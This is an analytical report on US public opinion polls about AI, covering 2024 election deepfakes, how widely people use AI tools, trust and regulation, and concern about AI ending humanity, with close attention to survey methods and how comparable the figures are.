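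A single survey also cannot show whether coverage makes people afraid or fear leads them to seek out more coverage. Older people watch more television and worry more about new technology, so age may account for some of the link. The researchers acknowledge that other factors could explain it, and that people often misjudge how much news they consume.

A survey from August 2023 cannot show how people responded to the events of January 2024. That would require interviewing the same people before and after. Holliday and colleagues did this for the November election with 403 members of YouGov's panel, so the method was available. No such comparison has been found for the robocall.

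### Deepfakes in the 2024 campaign

Elon University's *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that 78% of respondents in the April poll expected abuses of AI to affect the outcome of the presidential election.

Trump supporters shared AI-generated pictures showing him among Black voters, as Dartmouth noted, and Yan and colleagues mention that Trump himself shared AI-generated images of Taylor Swift. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI that the magazine *Wired* had collected from elections around the world. They found no intention to deceive in half of the cases, and judged that material similar to the deceptive half could have been made cheaply without AI. The collection contains only cases that became public, so it would miss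 fakes that spread through private messages or calls that nobody reported.

None of this evidence measures whether deepfakes changed votes. Experiments cited by Yan and colleagues show that political messages written by AI can persuade people, sometimes better than messages written by humans, but those experiments tested written messages, not faked recordings. The evidence doesn't show that deepfakes had no effect, but claims that they would decide the election have found little support.

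*Don't Panic Yet*, a review published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that alarm about AI and elections could itself lower people's trust in democracy and lead to poor policy. Polling around the vote suggests that trust depends heavily on whether people's preferred candidate wins. Holliday and colleagues asked about 1,000 people just before election day, and another 1,000 just after it, whether the result would reflect, or had reflected, voters' preferences. Agreement rose from 13.8% to 63.2% among Republicans, whose candidate won, and fell from 28% to 20% among Democrats.

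## Use of AI tools and concern about human extinction

Most people who gave YouGov these opinions about deepfakes and politics had not recently used a chatbot. In its 14–18 March survey, YouGov asked which types of AI people had used in the past month, and 23% chose text generation and 22% chatbots. The two shares can't be added together, because a program like ChatGPT fits both descriptions. Facial recognition and virtual assistants each had 15%, image generation 10% and robots 4%.

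### How many people used AI tools

Many respondents seem to have been unsure what counts as AI. When YouGov asked how often they used "artificial intelligence (AI) tools", only 44% gave an answer other than "never" or "not sure". YouGov then asked the same people which types they had used in the past month. 38% chose "none of the above" and 11% were not sure, so about 51% must have picked at least one type, which is more than had said they used AI at all. The most likely explanation is that people who unlock a phone with their face or talk to a virtual assistant don't think of these as AI tools until they see them on a list.

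In each of its four March surveys, which together took eight days, YouGov asked how often people used AI tools. The "ever" figures in this table are the sums of the published answers from "multiple times per day" down to "less frequently than monthly".

| Survey (March 2024) | Position among published questions | Ever | Never | Not sure | Ever, leaving out "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–18 March, general views | 8th | 44% | 37% | 20% | 54% |
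| 15–18 March, employment | 4th | 51% | 35% | 15% | 59% |
| 18–21 March, AI's abilities | 3rd | 52% | 36% | 14% | 59% |
| 19–21 March, regulation | 5th | 48% | 34% | 17% | 59% |

The lowest and highest figures are 8 points apart. To find how large a gap chance could produce between two surveys, square their margins of error, add them and take the square root:

√(3.9² + 3.8²) = 5.4 points.

The gap is larger than that, but this comparison slightly overstates the evidence against chance. Four surveys allow six comparisons, and the largest of the six gaps has to reach about 7.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Rounding also affects the gap. Subtracting "never" and "not sure" from 100 gives 43% and 50%, a gap of 7 points. Chance alone could just about account for the difference, but something else probably contributed.

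The share who had never used AI tools hardly changed, from 34% to 37%. The survey with the lowest use also had the most "not sure" answers, which seem to explain part of its gap with the other three. Without those respondents, the gap shrinks to about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

Question order may explain why more people were unsure in that survey. Respondents had already been asked how much they knew about AI and what first came to mind when they thought of it, and slightly more chose robots (21%) than chatbots (19%). People who have just been thinking about robots may be unsure whether a spelling checker is an AI tool. In the surveys of 18–21 March and 19–21 March, the question on AI tools instead followed questions about AI's effects on society and on people's own lives, which gave no examples of what AI might be. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because YouGov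 did not assign the question orders at random and did not publish all the questions.

The size of the later increase in AI use depends on which survey is the baseline. YouGov found in December 2024 that 59% used AI tools, and described this as a slight increase from 51% in March, the figure from its employment survey. YouGov's main article on the March results had reported 44%, which would make the increase 15 points instead of 8. The four surveys average 49%, so the best estimate is a rise of about 10 points.

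YouGov's employment survey gives a clearer picture of AI use because it asked whether people had ever used AI for each of 20 purposes. Looking up the answer to a question was the most common (39%), followed by amusing themselves (33%) and translating text (27%). Among people with jobs, 51% never used AI tools at work. A surprisingly high 16% had asked AI for advice on a personal matter and 15% had talked to it for companionship, though 60% would not consider using it for companionship. Careless respondents in an opt-in panel can inflate small shares like these.

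### Pew's figures on ChatGPT

A month earlier, Pew Research Center (2024) asked its randomly recruited panel a narrower question, about ChatGPT. In the survey of 7–11 February, 23% of adults said they had ever used it, up from 18% in July 2023, and 34% had heard nothing about it. Use at work was growing faster, with 20% of employed adults saying they had used ChatGPT for work tasks, up from 12% in July 2023 and 8% in March 2023.

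Most of YouGov's figures for AI tool use are more than double Pew's 23%. The results do not conflict, because Pew asked about one named product while YouGov let respondents decide what counted as an AI tool. YouGov's panel may also include too many early adopters of new technology, but the two sets of questions differ too much to show how much this affects the figures.

Only 2% of adults in Pew's survey had used ChatGPT for information about the presidential election, and 38% had little or no trust in election information from it. In early 2024, voters were far more likely to encounter AI in politics through content someone else had made with it than by using it themselves.

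*Polls* (2026), a repost of an article from the technology site Futurism, reports Pew's 2026 finding that 49% of adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. About a quarter use them daily. The 33% is the right baseline because the 23% covers only ChatGPT.

### General mood, trust and regulation

In its main survey in March 2024, YouGov asked respondents how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose any number of words. The most common choice was "cautious" (54%), followed by "concerned" (49%) and "skeptical" (40%). Fewer chose "curious" (29%), "scared" (22%) or "excited" (19%). The leading answers were almost the same two years later. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey that ended on 2 April 2026, 54% were cautious, 47% concerned and 38% skeptical.

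People were more pessimistic about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. In the main survey, 42% expected the effects on society to be negative and 27% positive. For their own lives, 27% expected negative effects and 25% positive. More people thought AI was already making their life easier (31%) than harder (13%).

Respondents trusted AI more to provide accurate information than to make ethical decisions. On accuracy, 43% trusted it at least a fair amount and 45% trusted it little or not at all, while only 21% trusted it to make ethical decisions.

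Two-thirds (67%) of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, including 41% who wanted much more; 5% wanted less. In the separate survey of 19–21 March, 58% wanted more regulation of the technology industry, but only 20% wanted much more. Demand for regulation seems stronger for AI than for technology in general, though the two surveys used different samples.

In the same survey, only 28% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and 26% had that much confidence in the government's ability to regulate it effectively. Almost two-thirds (65%) had little or no confidence in the government's ability to do so. If the two samples are alike, at least 32% of Americans wanted more regulation but doubted the government could regulate well (67 + 65 − 100). They may want rules for their own sake, or may think weak regulation is better than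 leaving the companies alone, but YouGov did not ask which.

### Whether negative views rose after June 2023

In its article on the March survey, YouGov reported that 35% of Americans had thought AI was having a negative effect on society in June 2023, fewer than "the 42% who do today". The two figures come from different questions, so the 7-point gap may not reflect a real rise over those nine months, although it is larger than chance could easily explain.

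In June 2023, YouGov asked, "How would you describe the overall effects on society of the following technologies?" (*Views on AI*, 2023). Respondents rated the internet, smartphones and AI, and 35% rated AI's effects negative. When YouGov repeated the question in March 2024, 36% did, and the positive share fell from 29% to 26%. Both changes could be due to chance. The 42% comes from another question in the same March survey, about whether AI's effects on society "will be" positive or negative, so it isn't directly comparable with the June 2023 figure.

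Negative answers were 6 points more common on the question about AI's future than on the technology question, both in December 2024 and in early 2026. In December 2024, the shares were 34% and 28%. In January 2026, YouGov found that 49% expected negative effects in the future. A few weeks later, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* (2026) reported 43% on a near repeat of the technology question. People appear to judge AI's future more harshly than its record so far, or to judge AI less harshly when they rate it beside other technologies.

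Opinion of AI became more negative, but later than YouGov's article suggested. The share giving a negative answer to the question about the future was between 41% and 47% in the four March 2024 surveys and fell to 34% in December 2024. It then rose to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, according to YouGov (2025).

### Expectations of machine intelligence

In the main March survey, 14% said AI was already more intelligent than people and another 44% thought it was very or somewhat likely to become so eventually. A year later, the figures were 13% and 47% (YouGov, 2025).

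These beliefs may not be firm. In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reported that 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence". Seven months earlier, 60% had said that AI already had surpassed it or probably would. Opinion could have reversed in between, but more likely many people will call either statement likely when asked about it.

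Expectations of AI's future abilities were also modest. On 18–21 March YouGov asked how AI would compare with professionals at 22 tasks in ten years' time. Most people (57%) expected it to be better at translating, and 44% at creating software. Only 33% expected it to be better at scientific research, 15% at running a business and 12% at making complex ethical decisions. Since June 2023, the share expecting AI to do better had held steady for translation, software and weather forecasting, but had fallen from 30% to 22% for driving cars and from 37% to 31% for diagnosing illness.

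### The extinction question over time

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". In March 2024, 15% were very concerned and 24% somewhat concerned, making 39% in all. Slightly more (44%) were not very or not at all concerned, and 16% were not sure.

| Date | Type of poll | People | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
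| 3 April 2023 | One-day question | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | Survey, with a modified question | 1,000 citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | One-day question | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | Survey | 1,073 citizens | 39% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | Survey | 1,110 citizens | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | Survey | 1,132 citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | Survey | 1,112 citizens | 43% |

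YouGov ran the first poll, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause in some AI development. Just before asking about concern, YouGov had asked respondents about that pause and quoted the leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have alarmed them. So YouGov ran a second poll a few days later with the pause question moved to the end. It also asked first whether AI could end humanity at all, and didn't ask the 10% who thought this impossible how concerned they were. YouGov again reported 46%, so the original order probably did little to raise the figure.

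The November 2023 and March 2024 polls fall on either side of the Biden robocall and the Taylor Swift images. Concern fell by 4 points between them, but more people were unsure in March. In November, YouGov found 43% concerned, 47% not concerned and 11% not sure. Leaving out the unsure gives

November 2023: 43 ÷ (43 + 47) = 48%

March 2024: 39 ÷ (39 + 44) = 47%.

Among people who took a side, there was almost no change. Even the original 4-point fall could be due to chance, which could produce a change of about 5 points if the November weights varied as much as those in March. There is no sign that the January events made people more afraid of extinction, and little reason to expect it, since a cloned voice is a far less serious threat.

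The fall from April 2023 is better supported. The first poll was so large that chance hardly affects its result, and concern still fell from 53% to 47% by March 2024 when unsure respondents are left out. Most of that drop had happened by November 2023. The decline after March 2024 could be chance. The rise from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025 is only just larger than chance would normally produce.

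A political divide has since opened. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

### What "concerned" measures

"Concerned" could describe how likely people think extinction is or how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred might reasonably be very concerned because so much is at stake, while someone who expects AI to end humanity in a thousand years might not worry about it. The extinction question doesn't separate likelihood from severity, and it has no time limit.

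YouGov's second poll of April 2023 also asked about eight other ways humanity might end, and AI ranked fifth in the share of people concerned. Two-thirds (66%) were concerned about nuclear weapons and the same share about world war, followed by a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion, which suggests that some people will express concern about almost any catastrophe on a list. Part of the 46% for AI probably reflects the same habit.

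Naming a cause also seems to create concern. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning any causes, and 43% of respondents were concerned. A few questions later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. At least 23% of respondents must therefore have been concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race even though they had not expressed concern when asked about its end in general.

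Older people were much more negative than younger people about AI's effect on politics in March 2024, but in April 2023 concern about extinction was twice as high among under-30s (60%) as among people aged 65 or over (30%). Concern was also higher among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often (63%) than among those who never did (37%). Frequent users may have been more impressed by what AI could do, and they were probably younger. Careless respondents who chose high answers throughout would also be counted as both frequent users and concerned about extinction.

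Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll released on 30 September 2026, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The two polls asked different questions, so the gap between this figure and YouGov's 39% doesn't show that fear nearly doubled. A system that could potentially threaten survival is much easier to imagine than one that will end the human race. Quinnipiac's wording also covers harm by people using AI, which worried its respondents more (52%) than harm by autonomous AI agents (33%).

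About 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on human survival, compared with 16% in YouGov's March survey. Excluding these people narrows the gap between the polls from 34 points to about 27, so they explain only a small part of it. The rest must come from the wording, how each pollster found its respondents, and two and a half years of events, but nobody can work out from these two polls how much each contributed. Concern has probably risen since March 2024, given the change among liberals on YouGov's own question, but by much less than 34 points.

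Even people who think extinction is likely seldom treat AI as a leading political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% did both. The title overstates the result, because voters limited to two choices may put the cost of living and health care first and still care about AI. Many of the 27% may also have hardly considered the question before the pollster asked.
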